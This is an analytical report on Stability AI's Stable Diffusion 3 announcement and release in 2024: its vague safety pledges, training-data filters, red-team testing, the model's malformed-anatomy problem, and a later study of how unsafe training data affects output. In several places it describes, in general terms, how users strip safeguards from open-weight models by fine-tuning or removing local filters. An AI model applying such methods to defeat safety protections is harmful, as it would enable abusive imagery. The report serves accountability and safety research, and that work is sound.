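# The Stable Diffusion 3 early preview announcement of February 2024 and its safety pledges

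## The announcement of February 2024 and what it promised

Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) is a family of AI models that turn written descriptions into pictures. Stability AI, a London start-up, announced it on 22 February 2024 in a short post on its website. The public could not yet use the models, but the company opened a waitlist for an early preview and promised an open release later. The post included one paragraph on safety. On 12 June 2024 Stability AI published SD3 Medium, the family's 2-billion-parameter model, which soon became notorious for generating malformed human bodies.

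Stability AI planned to let people download SD3, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Its safety assurances therefore mattered more than the loose ones often found in launch posts, most of which matter little because the company can fix a fault in its product later.

### Hosted models and open weights

A text-to-image model learns from a very large collection of captioned pictures. Ben Brooks (2023), then Stability AI's head of public policy, told the US Senate that such models analyse vast datasets to learn how words and ideas relate to visual features. The user types an instruction, called a prompt, and the model applies what it has learned to produce a picture. A diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, starts with noise that resembles television static and removes it over many steps until a picture remains. The model stores what it has learned in its weights,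 the numbers that training adjusts. Stability AI planned versions of SD3 with between 800 million and 8 billion of these numbers, also called parameters. Larger versions can render more complex scenes but need more powerful computers.

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let people use the model through an app or an API (a way for one program to send requests to another). The company then receives every prompt. It can refuse the prompt, inspect the picture before delivering it, close the user's account or switch the model off.

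With open weights, the developer publishes the numbers that make up the model. A July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, describes the consequences. Users can alter the model by merging it with other models or by fine-tuning it, that is, training it further on a smaller set of data at a fraction of the original cost. A hostile user can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning and share the result. The developer also cannot withdraw the model, because people who already have copies can keep sharing them even after it deletes the files from a distribution site such as Hugging Face. Since the model runs on the user's own machine, the developer does not see the prompts or pictures. Any filter that comes with the download also runs on that machine, so the user can remove it.

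People also talk hosted models into breaking their rules, and Kapoor and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that users can train away protections where a company sells fine-tuning as a service. But only models with open weights can't be taken back once released. Nobody has since found a dependable remedy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, bad actors can still disable safeguards by retraining a model on harmful examples, and it remains uncertain how well the newer protections work in real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the spread of risks from released weights as irreversible.

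The developer of an open model therefore has to do most of its safety work before release, by choosing the training data, adjusting the finished model, testing it and deciding whether to publish it. For SD3, that meant doing the work between February and June.

### Why safety was a sore point

Stability AI took over the exclusive development of Stable Diffusion in 2022 and soon faced criticism from two sides. That November it released Stable Diffusion 2, having removed explicit images from the training data. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, told users that letting a model generate both children and pornography would lead to disaster, so one of them had to be removed. Fortune (2022) reported that the company still faced accusations of censorship.

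Far more serious criticism came on 20 December 2023, when David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). He had searched for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion online images and captions. Developers had used parts of the index to train the Stable Diffusion series. Thiel compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse material, then looked for other images that closely resembled the matches and ran automatic classifiers. Outside organisations checked the new candidates.

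404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that the search found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside parties validated 1,008. That is roughly one suspected image in every 1.8 million. Thiel cautioned that these images had not necessarily changed the output drastically, because a model that has learned about sexual activity and about children can combine the two without having seen an abuse image. He thought they probably had some influence, and worried especially about repeated pictures of the same victims. The finding is better evidence of careless data collection than of what caused any particular harmful picture. LAION, the German non-profit behind the index, took its datasets down at once, and 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) later reported that LAION-5B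 had returned with thousands of links removed.

The finding concerned Stability AI directly, since it had funded the development of LAION-5B. The company replied that it had filtered the LAION data before training. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* relayed its statement that it had also put in place filters against unsafe prompts and outputs "when users interact with models on our platform". The words "on our platform" limit these filters to the hosted service.

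An older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI says it did not release, had already shown what happens outside the platform. Thiel called it the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. "We can't take that back," Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, because the model was on many people's own machines. According to NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, people make AI-generated CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery with open models well below 10 billion parameters. Every planned size of SD3 was below 10 billion.

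### What the company had already promised the White House

Before the SD3 post, Stability AI had also publicly committed to testing its systems. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that it was one of eight companies to join a set of voluntary commitments on 12 September 2023. According to the fact sheet's summary, the companies would test their systems internally and externally before release, with some of the testing done by independent experts.

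The full text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), is more specific. It commits companies to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output so that its developer can find the weakness. The tests are to cover misuse, societal risks and national security, and to involve independent domain experts "for all major public releases of new models within scope". For each significant release, the company is to publish a report on its safety evaluations, the model's important limitations and the results of adversarial testing. Other clauses call for rewarding outsiders who report flaws and for adding watermarks or similar signs of origin to generated images.

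The first seven companies signed a version in July, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), that covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. The September text covers any model more powerful overall than the signatory's own best. Stability AI introduced SD3 as "our most capable text-to-image model", so by the company's own description the family is in scope. The smallest SD3 models are open to some argument, since a company might say that a cut-down SD3 was no stronger than its best existing model.

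The commitments are voluntary, and they set no minimum number of testers and no score that a model must reach. Despite these weaknesses, they are much more definite than what Stability AI wrote five months later.

### The pledges in the post

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3* has seven short paragraphs, including one of five sentences on safety. That paragraph and the lines on the preview and the technical report together contain seven pledges that a reader could later check.

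1. Reasonable steps against misuse. The company wrote that it "have taken and continue to take reasonable steps" to prevent misuse "by bad actors". The word "reasonable" fixes no level of effort. A reader can check whether identifiable steps exist and whether they answer the kinds of misuse that the company already knew about.
2. Safety from training to deployment. Safety "starts when we begin training our model" and continues through testing, evaluation and deployment. This is easier to check, because each stage should leave its own evidence: a description of the data filtering (a research paper in March would supply some), test results, and conditions on use.
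3. Numerous safeguards already in place. Stability AI said that it had introduced these "in preparation for this early preview", so by its own account they existed on 22 February and it could have listed them. The phrase leaves open how many would survive the move to open weights. A filter on the preview's prompts would protect the preview and nothing else.
4. Continued collaboration with "researchers, experts, and our community". Evidence would be the names of people or organisations, an account of what they examined, and some sign that the company acted on what they found. The wording is slippery. The main verb of the sentence is "expect", and what the company expects is to "innovate further with integrity"; the collaboration comes in as the means.
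5. A preview that improves safety. The company described the preview as a crucial source of lessons for making the model better and safer before the weights came out. To keep this pledge it had to learn something about safety from preview users and change the model, or the terms of its release, before publishing the weights.
6. A "detailed technical report soon". Whether it appeared is a matter of record. The company did not say that the report would deal with safety, and the sentence follows one about the model's architecture.
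7. An open release. The post gives no date and no licence, and leaves open whether every size from 800 million to 8 billion parameters would come out.

The last two pledges are the firmest, and neither is directly about safety. The promise of an open release works against the others, because the company gives up control over how people use the model when it keeps that promise.

### What the company left out, and how the press read it

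Stability AI did not name any safeguards or outside testers, give any test results, or say what the models would have to achieve or avoid before release. It also said nothing about training data, two months after the LAION finding and while a Getty Images lawsuit over 12 million photographs was under way.

Several journalists noticed how vague the safety pledges were. Techzine's *Stable Diffusion 3 text-to-image model now available* wrote that Stability AI "has not disclosed the specific security settings". PetaPixel's *Stability AI Preview Next-Gen AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion 3* complained of "scant details" and said the company had disclosed almost nothing about training data and rather more about safety. The Decoder's *Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3 preview boasts superior image and text generation* noted the same gap and added that models open to fine-tuning are easy targets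 for misuse. In *Stable Diffusion 3 Unveiled With Legible Text And Multiple Subjects*, Zak Killian (2024) quoted the phrase about reasonable steps and commented, "We're not sure exactly what that means". Killian, an enthusiastic user of Stable Diffusion, feared instead that the model would be as restricted as the hosted services. The dispute over Stable Diffusion 2 was still unresolved, and the announcement's safety paragraph was vague enough for each side to imagine the outcome it disliked.

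Other outlets reported stronger commitments than Stability AI had made. SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI announces early preview of Stable Diffusion 3 text-to-image model* (2024) said the company would work with researchers and others to build best practices in AI safety, which goes further than the original wording. Engadget's *Stable Diffusion 3 is a new AI image generator* (2024) reported that OpenAI was having experts in misinformation and hateful content test its new video model, then wrote that Stability AI "said it's doing the same". Stability AI had said only that it was collaborating with experts and had not mentioned testing by them.

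The video model was Sora, which OpenAI had announced on 15 February. OpenAI's *Sora* named the fields its red-teamers came from (misinformation, hateful content and bias) and described a tool for detecting Sora videos, a plan to attach data about their origin, and classifiers to screen prompts and finished frames. It gave no test results or release criterion either. Most of the controls it described work only on a hosted service, so Stability AI could not simply have copied the list for an open model.

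Still, Stability AI's brevity can be defended. SD3 was unfinished (the company wrote that the suite "currently" ranged from 800 million to 8 billion parameters), so a detailed account of its safeguards might have been out of date within weeks. Publishing how a prompt filter works also helps people get round it. A preview that comes before the weights is a form of staged release, which, as NTIA explains, is meant to allow time for safety research and for risks to emerge before access widens, so one would not expect findings on the first day. Under the White House commitments, the duty to publish test results applies to public releases, so no such report was yet due in February.

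These points are a better excuse for the missing results than for the failure to name the safeguards. The company said that it had already introduced its safeguards, and it could have described them in general terms without helping anyone evade them. Secrecy also doesn't make a training-data filter more effective, because a user who knows that the developer removed explicit images cannot put them back by rewording a prompt. Stability AI had itself argued for openness about AI safety. In a statement to Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues, Brooks said that hard questions about AI, including safety, "are best scrutinized out in the open". On its standing safety page, *Stable Safety*, the company commends open models because researchers and authorities can "look under the hood".

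The problem with that last argument is that outsiders can inspect an open model only once they have the weights, and by then the developer can act on their findings only in its next model. Outside criticism could change SD3 itself only if it came during the preview, from people who knew what the company had done and what it planned to test. The February post gave few details, but this did limited harm as long as Stability AI supplied them before it published the weights.

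## From the preview to the June release: which safeguards were built and described

Stability AI's researchers gave the first concrete account of a safeguard in March 2024, in their paper on how they built SD3, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024). The paper mainly covers architecture and training methods, but one paragraph, headed "Pre-Training Mitigations", lists three filters that the researchers applied to the training images.

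### The filters in the March paper

The researchers used detection programs to find and remove sexually explicit pictures. They also removed duplicates and pictures that their rating systems scored as unattractive.

Only the filter for explicit images targets the kind of picture that had caused trouble for earlier versions of Stable Diffusion. The aesthetic filter is meant to improve image quality. Removing duplicates addresses a different harm, which the researchers call regurgitation. A model trained on many copies of the same picture may reproduce it almost exactly, which can infringe the photographer's copyright or the privacy of the person shown. Removing duplicates also slightly addresses Thiel's concern about repeated pictures of the same abuse victims, although it would remove only copies of the same picture and leave different pictures of the same child.

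Esser and colleagues describe the filter for explicit images in a single sentence. They do not name the detection programs, give the score at which they discarded a picture, or report what share of the collection they discarded. They cite a 2022 work by Nichol for the claim that filtering constrains unwanted abilities, but report no test of whether the finished model could still produce explicit images. Their list has no filter for violence or for known abuse images. Some of these omissions are excusable in a paper about a way of training image models, but the researchers did test the training method extensively, comparing 61 variants on two datasets before choosing one.

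They put much more work into removing duplicates. They used a copy-detection model called SSCD to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. Comparing every pair of images would take far too long in a collection this large, so they grouped the embeddings into 16,000 clusters and searched only within each cluster. When two images were more alike than a set threshold, they deleted one. To choose their thresholds, they tried several on 1,000 random clusters and plotted how much data each would remove.

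They then adapted a method by Carlini and colleagues for extracting memorised images from a model. Each generation starts from different noise, so repeating a prompt should produce different images unless the model has memorised one, in which case that image will tend to recur. The researchers took the 350,000 most-duplicated examples in the training data, generated 500 images from each example's text prompt, and looked for groups of at least ten closely matching images. They divided each image into 16 tiles and compared images by the largest difference between corresponding tiles, because whole-image comparisons repeatedly flagged images as copies when they only shared a grey background.

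Removing near-duplicates left about a fifth as many apparent copies as removing only exact duplicates. The copies are only apparent because the procedure compares generated images with each other, not with the training images. The researchers ran this test on small models they had trained for the purpose, using the older Stable Diffusion 2.1 design, rather than on SD3. The result is therefore decent evidence that removing near-duplicates reduces copying, but much weaker evidence about how often SD3 copies its training data.

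Stability AI could have tested its filter for explicit images with a similar comparison. It could have trained two small models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered, given both the same prompts and counted the explicit images each produced. If it did this, it did not put the result in the paper.

The paper also covers a later stage, at which a developer can teach a model to avoid certain pictures. The researchers tuned the 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter models with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's choices between images, with the stated aim of improving quality. On 128 test captions, human raters preferred the tuned models for following the prompt and for general quality, but the researchers did not ask them about safety.

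### The preview and the April launch

Metz and Bergen (2024) reported on 23 March, in *Stability AI's Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny*, that Mostaque had resigned after quarrels with investors and waves of senior departures, and that Shan Shan Wong and Christian Laforte had become interim co-chief executives.

The same month, Stability AI told the NTIA that once a model was released, its original developers "may have limited visibility or control over downstream activity", and that different actors might share responsibility for reducing risk. Its submission, *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), mentions SD3 as forthcoming. During the preview, however, Stability AI still had full control of SD3.

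On 17 April Stability AI opened SD3 and a faster version, SD3 Turbo, to developers through its API, as SiliconANGLE's *Stable Diffusion 3 now available via API providing access to developers* (2024) reported. In its announcement, *Stable Diffusion 3 API Now Available*, the company promised to keep improving the model before releasing the weights. It also reprinted most of February's safety paragraph but left out the sentence about "numerous safeguards".

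The omission probably means little. Laforte told VentureBeat at the launch that the company had "implemented a number of safeguards that help prevent misuse of SD3", but did not name them. Laforte also said the company was refining the safeguards "based on user feedback", without describing the feedback.

*Understanding Content Filtering and Safeguards at Stability AI*, a company help article by Lopez last modified on 23 June 2024, describes a system on the hosted service that checked both prompts and finished images, and blurred or blocked whatever it flagged. Customers whose harmless pictures were blurred could report this through a form, and the company used the reports to make the filter more accurate. Such reports show where a filter is too strict but are much less likely to show what it misses, because a user who has got an abusive picture past the filter has no reason to report it.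 Customers could also ask the company to switch off its default safeguards so that they could use their own.

In May, Stability AI put SD3 on the chat platform Discord through a bot called Stable Artisan. VentureBeat's *Stability AI sows gen AI discord with Stable Artisan* quoted the company as saying the launch gave it a chance "to monitor user behavior". Beyond these remarks, there is no known public record of what Stability AI learned about safety from the preview. In its July *License Update*, the company looked back on its testing and mentioned how well the model followed prompts and the diversity, detail and overall quality of its pictures.

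Despite that silence, the company could have learned something and adjusted its filters. But a better filter on its servers could not protect a downloaded model. The API customers in April were also using a different model, which the company's FAQ identifies as the 8-billion-parameter "Large" version. In June the company published the weights of the 2-billion-parameter SD3 Medium, so any weakness that customers had found in the large model would have needed checking again in the smaller one.

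### What the company wrote in June

Laforte announced the release date on 3 June at Computex, a trade fair in Taipei, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium now available as open source* (2024). Stability AI published the weights nine days later. It described its safety work in a release post, an FAQ page and a model card, a document that sets out a model's data, uses and limits.

The safety section of Stability AI's *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* is largely the February paragraph again. The opening sentence, the one about "reasonable steps" against misuse and the one about safety starting with training are the same, apart from the added word "Medium" and a dropped "the". The other changes are more interesting:

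- In February the company had "introduced numerous safeguards" in preparation for the preview. In June it had "developed and implemented numerous safeguards to prevent harms". The new wording drops the link to the preview and states a purpose, but still names no safeguard.
- The June post adds a claim of "extensive internal and external testing of this model". February's paragraph had mentioned testing only as one of the stages through which safety continues. The new claim is firmer because it describes finished work on a particular model, though the post does not identify the outside testers.
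- In February the company expected to innovate with integrity "as we approach the model's public release". In April and June this became "as we continue to improve the model". After a release, improvements reach only people who choose to download a new version.
- The June safety section ends with a link to the company's standing safety page.

Stability AI edited this post on 5 July, so some of it may not be the text of 12 June. The claim about testing seems to be original, because Creative Bloq's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is another leap forward for AI image generation* reported it while the downloadable model was still available only for non-commercial use.

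The post now puts SD3 Medium under a Community License in one place and under the Non-Commercial Research Community License in another. The non-commercial licence is the original one. The Decoder reported on 12 June that people could download the weights under a non-commercial research licence, or under a Creator License that started at $20 a month for small companies. The Community License came later, with a text that Stability AI (2024) dates to 5 July. It allows free commercial use by people and businesses with annual revenue of up to $1 million.

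Stability AI's FAQ, *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, gives a little more detail than the post. In it, the company says it trained the model on filtered data, which "makes it harder for the model to generate harmful content downstream". It also says it added "embedded safeguards" and trained the model "to resist attempts to create unsafe content". It does not explain what the embedded safeguards were, or whether they included this training.

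The model card has the same title as the FAQ and is the most informative of the June documents. In the version under the original licence, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, the company said it had pre-trained the model on 1 billion images, then fine-tuned it on 30 million images chosen for high aesthetic quality and particular content or styles, and on 3 million preference images. It described the data as synthetic data and filtered public data. As in March, it did not say how many explicit images it had removed.

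The card also lists the harms that the company and outside testers tested the model for: child sexual abuse and exploitation, extreme violence and gore, sexually explicit content, and nonconsensual nudity. All except violence and gore are sexual harms, which the March filter for explicit images could plausibly reduce. Neither document describes a specific filter for violence. The list leaves out political disinformation and the impersonation of real people, although the card warns that the company had not trained the model to represent people or events factually.

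Stability AI wrote that it had tested mainly in English, that the tests might not cover every harm, and that filtering did not guarantee the removal of all harmful content. The card describes what the testers looked for but gives no results. It omits the number of prompts, the share that produced a forbidden picture, and the score that would have stopped the release.

The company also advised developers to run their own tests and add protections suited to their products. This advice suits a business building a children's drawing app, which knows its users and can put a filter in front of the model, but it does nothing to stop a person who downloads the model to make abusive pictures. For deliberate misuse, the card lists "technical limitations", education of developers and users, and the acceptable use policy.

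### What still worked after the download

According to its safety page, Stability AI applies data filters to the models it develops and filters prompts and outputs in its "hosted applications and APIs". The company's later *Annual Integrity Transparency Report*, covering April 2024 to April 2025, describes text filters for prompts, a classifier for sexual images, and a check of uploaded pictures against a database of known CSAM. Human moderators also review flagged material. In that year the company sent 13 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which it could do because the activity took place on its own systems.

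The report is also the best available clue to what the "embedded safeguards" of June were. Stability AI wrote that before releasing a model, it uses "fine-tuning and safety LoRAs", guided by what its red-teamers find. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a way to adjust a finished model that takes little computation. Each layer holds its weights in a large grid of numbers, *W*. The developer leaves *W* unchanged, trains two much thinner grids, *B* and *A*, and adds their product, so that the layer now computes with *W* + *BA*. A safety LoRA would use this small correction to steer the model away from unwanted pictures. The report covers many models, and Stability AI does not state in it that SD3 Medium contained a safety LoRA, so this reading is likely but not certain.

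If the developer merges a correction of this kind into the weights, it is distributed with them, and rewording a prompt will not remove it. But a user can train a second correction to counteract it. Stability AI advertised SD3 Medium as good at this sort of learning, calling it "capable of absorbing nuanced details from small datasets" in its June post. That makes it easy to teach the model an illustrator's style, and presumably just as easy to teach it what the filters had kept out. Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion* had made a related complaint that the open release of the July 2023 version allowed anyone to remove its protections in new applications.

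The acceptable use policy applies to downloaded weights through the licence. Stability AI (2023) wrote the policy into an earlier version of its non-commercial licence, and the SD3 Medium model card extends it to users who fine-tune the model. To download the files from Hugging Face, people had to give a name, an email address and a country, and accept the licence. The only box they had to tick about their planned use of the model concerned commercial use.

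Enforcement is the weak point. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which may differ from the version in force in June 2024, expressly covers people who run the weights themselves. But the penalty it names for breaking the rules is loss of access to the company's products and services, and a user with a local copy does not need that access. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced such policies.

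Stability AI attaches signed provenance metadata to images made through its API. The metadata follows an industry standard called C2PA, names the model and marks the image as AI-made. The company acknowledged in its transparency report that it had not built this into its openly released models. It had also tried other kinds of watermark and found that they made the images worse.

| Safeguard | How it works | Does it still act once someone has the weights? |
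|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | The company removes explicit images before the model learns from them. | Yes, but users can supply the missing images by fine-tuning. |
| Training the model to resist | Further training, probably including safety LoRAs, steers the model away from unsafe pictures. | Yes, until a user trains it away. |
| Prompt and output filters | Programs on the company's servers check requests and pictures, then block or blur them. | No. Anyone who wants filters must add their own. |
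| Acceptable use policy | The licence forbids certain uses. | It still binds users on paper, but the company cannot see what they make. |
| Provenance metadata | The API adds a signed record to each file that marks it as AI-made. | No. |

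## Malformed people in SD3 Medium and the dispute over the cause

Stability AI released SD3 Medium on 12 June 2024, and the model often drew people with extra or fused limbs. Many users immediately thought this was a side effect of training-data filters or safety training, which continue to affect a model after people download it. The most popular explanation was that Stability AI had removed so many pictures of naked bodies from the training data that the model had never properly learned what a body looks like. This was a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests.

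### What users found

In its release post, Stability AI claimed success with "realism in hands and faces" and partly credited a 16-channel VAE. A VAE, or variational autoencoder, converts between pixels and a compressed version of the image, which the main model works on. More channels preserve more fine detail, which should help with fingernails and eyelashes. But a better VAE won't correct anatomical errors made by the main model, such as a third leg, and will only render them more sharply.

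PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* collected examples of malformed people from Reddit. The user quill18 ran one of the model's example workflows with the prompt "photograph of a person napping in a living room" and got a badly deformed figure. Another user posted a woman holding out her hands and joked that hand rendering had improved considerably. Techzine's *Stable Diffusion 3 is a step back for AI images of humans* described people with three legs and arms that merged into legs, and 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* mentioned women with upside-down bodies. People lying on grass became the standard example. The model was much better at lettering, which earlier image generators had often garbled.

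People tend to post their most grotesque failures, and none of these reports includes a count over a fixed set of prompts. The closest is from a user quoted by PetaPixel, who reported getting one decent picture in 20 from the same prompt. But the problem went beyond a few unlucky pictures, and in July Stability AI conceded that users had found "critical quality issues".

People lying down are probably hard for any image model to draw. Most photographs show people upright, with their heads near the top and their feet near the bottom, and a model can do well by learning that arrangement. A person lying on grass may have their head at any edge of the picture and half their limbs out of sight, and a model needs plenty of examples to learn these variations. The dispute was about whether SD3 Medium was trained on too few such examples, or had enough and failed to learn from them.

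### The case against the filter

Justin Maier, chief executive of Civitai, a site where people share image models, blamed "safety", meaning Stability AI's protection from liability for what people made with the model. Maier had made a similar complaint in December 2023 about SDXL, which the company had released in July 2023, arguing that a model that never learns to draw genitals will also draw fingers badly.

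Removing explicit pictures from the training data could plausibly make a model worse at drawing people in general. A model uses the same weights to draw every kind of picture, so what it learns about bodies from one kind can improve the others. Explicit pictures also show anatomy that clothes would hide, often in poses that are rare in holiday photos or advertisements.

404 Media could not confirm the explanation, and Stability AI did not answer its request for comment. The reporter's only evidence was the filter for explicit images described in the March research paper, and the filter's existence does not show that it caused the malformed bodies. Maier also offered no measurements and had an interest in the answer, since Civitai defends its users' freedom to make pornography.

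According to Maier, Stability AI had also filtered adult pictures out of SDXL's training data. Yet Techzine reported that SDXL Turbo, a version released in November 2023, did not have these problems with bodies. If both are right, filtering alone does not cause malformed bodies, so either the SD3 filter was stricter or something else had changed as well.

In its July 2024 licence update, Stability AI wrote that the problems mainly involved body poses and words that were "too rarely seen in the training set". The Decoder's *Stability AI apologizes for disappointing Stable Diffusion 3* repeated this explanation without addressing why the poses were rare, and the company did not explain why either.

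Its account is therefore compatible with the users' theory. A filter for explicit images can make pictures of people lying down rare, because explicit pictures often show that pose and a cautious filter may also discard harmless ones, such as a picture of someone in a swimsuit on a beach. In a hypothetical collection of a million pictures, 2,000 might show somebody lying down. If the filter removed 1,200 of those and 8,800 others, the whole collection would shrink by 1%, but the number of lying-down pictures would fall by 60%. The account is also compatible with a collection that had few such pictures from the start, or one from which the company's aesthetic filter had removed unflattering snapshots of people asleep on sofas.

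### The precedent of Stable Diffusion 2

The best evidence that filtering can harm pictures of people comes from an earlier model, Stable Diffusion 2.0. When Stability AI trained that model in 2022, it filtered the pictures with a classifier that estimated, from 0 to 1, how likely each one was to be unsafe. According to the model card, the company set the limit at 0.1, which is so strict that it excludes a picture the classifier rates as 85% likely to be harmless.

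Version 2.1 followed in December 2022. According to its model card, Stability AI trained it for 55,000 more steps with the limit still at 0.1, then another 155,000 with the limit at 0.98, which excludes only pictures that the classifier rates as almost certainly unsafe. Stability AI said at the time that the earlier filter had sharply reduced the number of people in the data, so users had to work harder to get good pictures of them. Researchers at the company AssemblyAI, quoted by Techzine, had reached a similar view, writing that the filter had left 2.0 with "a relatively reduced ability to depict humans".

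Comparing version 2.0 with its predecessor doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because Stability AI also replaced the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers for the image model. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, reported that Mostaque attributed the model's new difficulty with celebrities and artists' styles to changes like this one, and only the loss of explicit content to the cleaned data. Comparing 2.0 with 2.1 is more informative, because the company loosened the filter to bring back images of people, though it also trained the model for longer.

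Stability AI knew by the end of 2022 that an over-strict filter could remove too many ordinary images of people. It never published the filter threshold it used for SD3. It may have filtered too strictly again, or avoided that mistake and run into a different problem.

### Later training and the size of the model

The later safety training that Stability AI mentioned in its June FAQ could have done similar damage. If such training pushes a model away from naked bodies, it may also disturb what the model uses to draw clothed ones.

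This idea fits 404 Media's report that some users got better-formed bodies by putting sexual terms in the negative prompt, which describes what the picture should not contain. The later training may have tied those words to broken anatomy, so that steering away from the words also steered away from the damage. But this is a guess based on an anecdote, and there are more ordinary explanations, such as that pictures with those captions were of poor quality. Stability AI could have settled the matter by comparing pictures from the model before and after its safety training, but it has not published such a comparison.

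Better testimony supports a mismatch between the model and its training. In October 2024 Hanno Basse, Stability AI's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat (*Stable Diffusion 3.5 debuts as Stability AI aims to improve open models*) that several "model and dataset choices" made for the 8-billion-parameter model "were not optimal" for the smaller Medium. Unlike Maier and the Reddit users, Basse could see the training records. But Basse was also promoting a replacement product at the time, and it was convenient to attribute the problem to an engineering mistake that the company had since fixed.

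Basse did not say which choices were at fault, and the word "dataset" could include the filter. A large model may learn a pose from few examples where a model a quarter of its size fails. In that case, the scarcity of examples and the small size of the model would together cause the failure.

### A controlled test of filtering

In *No Safe Dose*, which appeared in May 2026, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues directly tested how unsafe training pictures affect an image model. They trained the same model several times on collections that differed in size and in their share of unsafe pictures. Felix Friedrich, the first author, works at Black Forest Labs, a competitor of Stability AI founded by its former researchers, and the company provided some of the computing resources.

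The researchers started with 7.94 million captioned pictures, all made by other image generators. An automatic classifier called LlavaGuard marked 96,000 of them, or 1.2%, as unsafe in one of nine categories, including nudity, violence and weapons. The researchers removed all the unsafe pictures from one version of the collection and duplicated them in two others until they made up 5% and 9.6% of the total. They trained a model on each version, using a rectified flow transformer, the same broad design as SD3, with 1.2 billion parameters in its main part.

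They then gave each model 9,000 adversarial prompts, intended to draw out unsafe pictures, and 1,000 harmless ones. They assessed the results with LlavaGuard.

| Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Unsafe outputs, adversarial prompts | Unsafe outputs, harmless prompts | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% | 28.1 |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% | 27.9 |
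| 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% | 28.0 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% | 27.7 |

More unsafe training pictures led to more unsafe output, but with diminishing effect. Raising their share of the training data from 0% to 1.2% added four percentage points to the rate of unsafe output, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. People who used harmless prompts would have noticed no difference. Three other classifiers ranked the models trained with 0%, 1.2% and 5% unsafe pictures in the same order, although the absolute rates they measured differed considerably.

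The figures vary from run to run. The researchers trained the 0% and 1.2% models five times each and generated five sets of pictures from each trained model. Single results for the 0% model ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%, but the averages, 17.7% for the 0% model and 21.8% for the 1.2% model, differ by too much to be chance.

The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, 26.2% of the output was unsafe when the collection held one million pictures, compared with 20.6% when it held nearly eight million. Sexual content and nudity tracked the training data most closely. Nudity rose from 2.7% of all outputs to 4.5% when the researchers left in the original 1.2% of unsafe pictures. This is decent support for Stability AI's decision to filter explicit images, whatever effect the filtering had on the model's pictures of people on grass.

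However, even the model trained on no pictures marked unsafe produced unsafe ones for about one prompt in six. A stricter filter, which discarded every picture that any of four classifiers had flagged, lowered the rate only to 13.6%. The rate rose to 23.1% when the researchers used real web photographs instead of synthetic pictures. Replacing the text encoder with one trained to avoid unsafe associations lowered it to 9.6%. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that a model can combine individually harmless parts into an unsafe picture. Thiel had given a similar warning about models that learn about children and about sex separately.

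Then they fine-tuned each model on about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four classifiers had labeled safe. The unsafe share rose for every model. For the one trained on 0% unsafe pictures, it rose 8.7 points, from 16.6% to 25.3%. The model lost most of its gain from filtering, although it remained the safest of the full-size set. The researchers think fine-tuning for looks makes a model more capable and realistic in general, and therefore better at unsafe pictures too.

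This matters for SD3 Medium because Stability AI also fine-tuned it on 30 million pictures after the filtering, to make its images look better. The experiment used a tiny set that the model saw many times, so the 8.7 points do not apply to SD3 Medium. The result is still a good reason to test a finished model for unsafe output rather than rely on the initial filter.

### Why the experiment does not settle the anatomy question

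Friedrich and colleagues used three general scores and found no measurable loss of quality from filtering, which seems to count against the users' theory. FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, stayed between 26.3 and 28.1 for all seven main models. CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, and ImageReward, which predicts how much people would like the picture, showed no systematic decline.

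All three are averages over 30,000 pictures made from captions of everyday scenes. If only a few hundred of those scenes include somebody lying down, the model could mangle every one of them and the average would hardly change. CLIPScore can also miss malformed bodies because it measures how well a picture matches its caption, and a woman with three legs on a lawn is still recognisably a woman on a lawn. Stability AI's own tests seem to have missed the problem in a similar way. According to its July account, general tests before release mostly favoured SD3 Medium over SDXL. Users then found that the prompt "woman lying on grass" produced malformed bodies.

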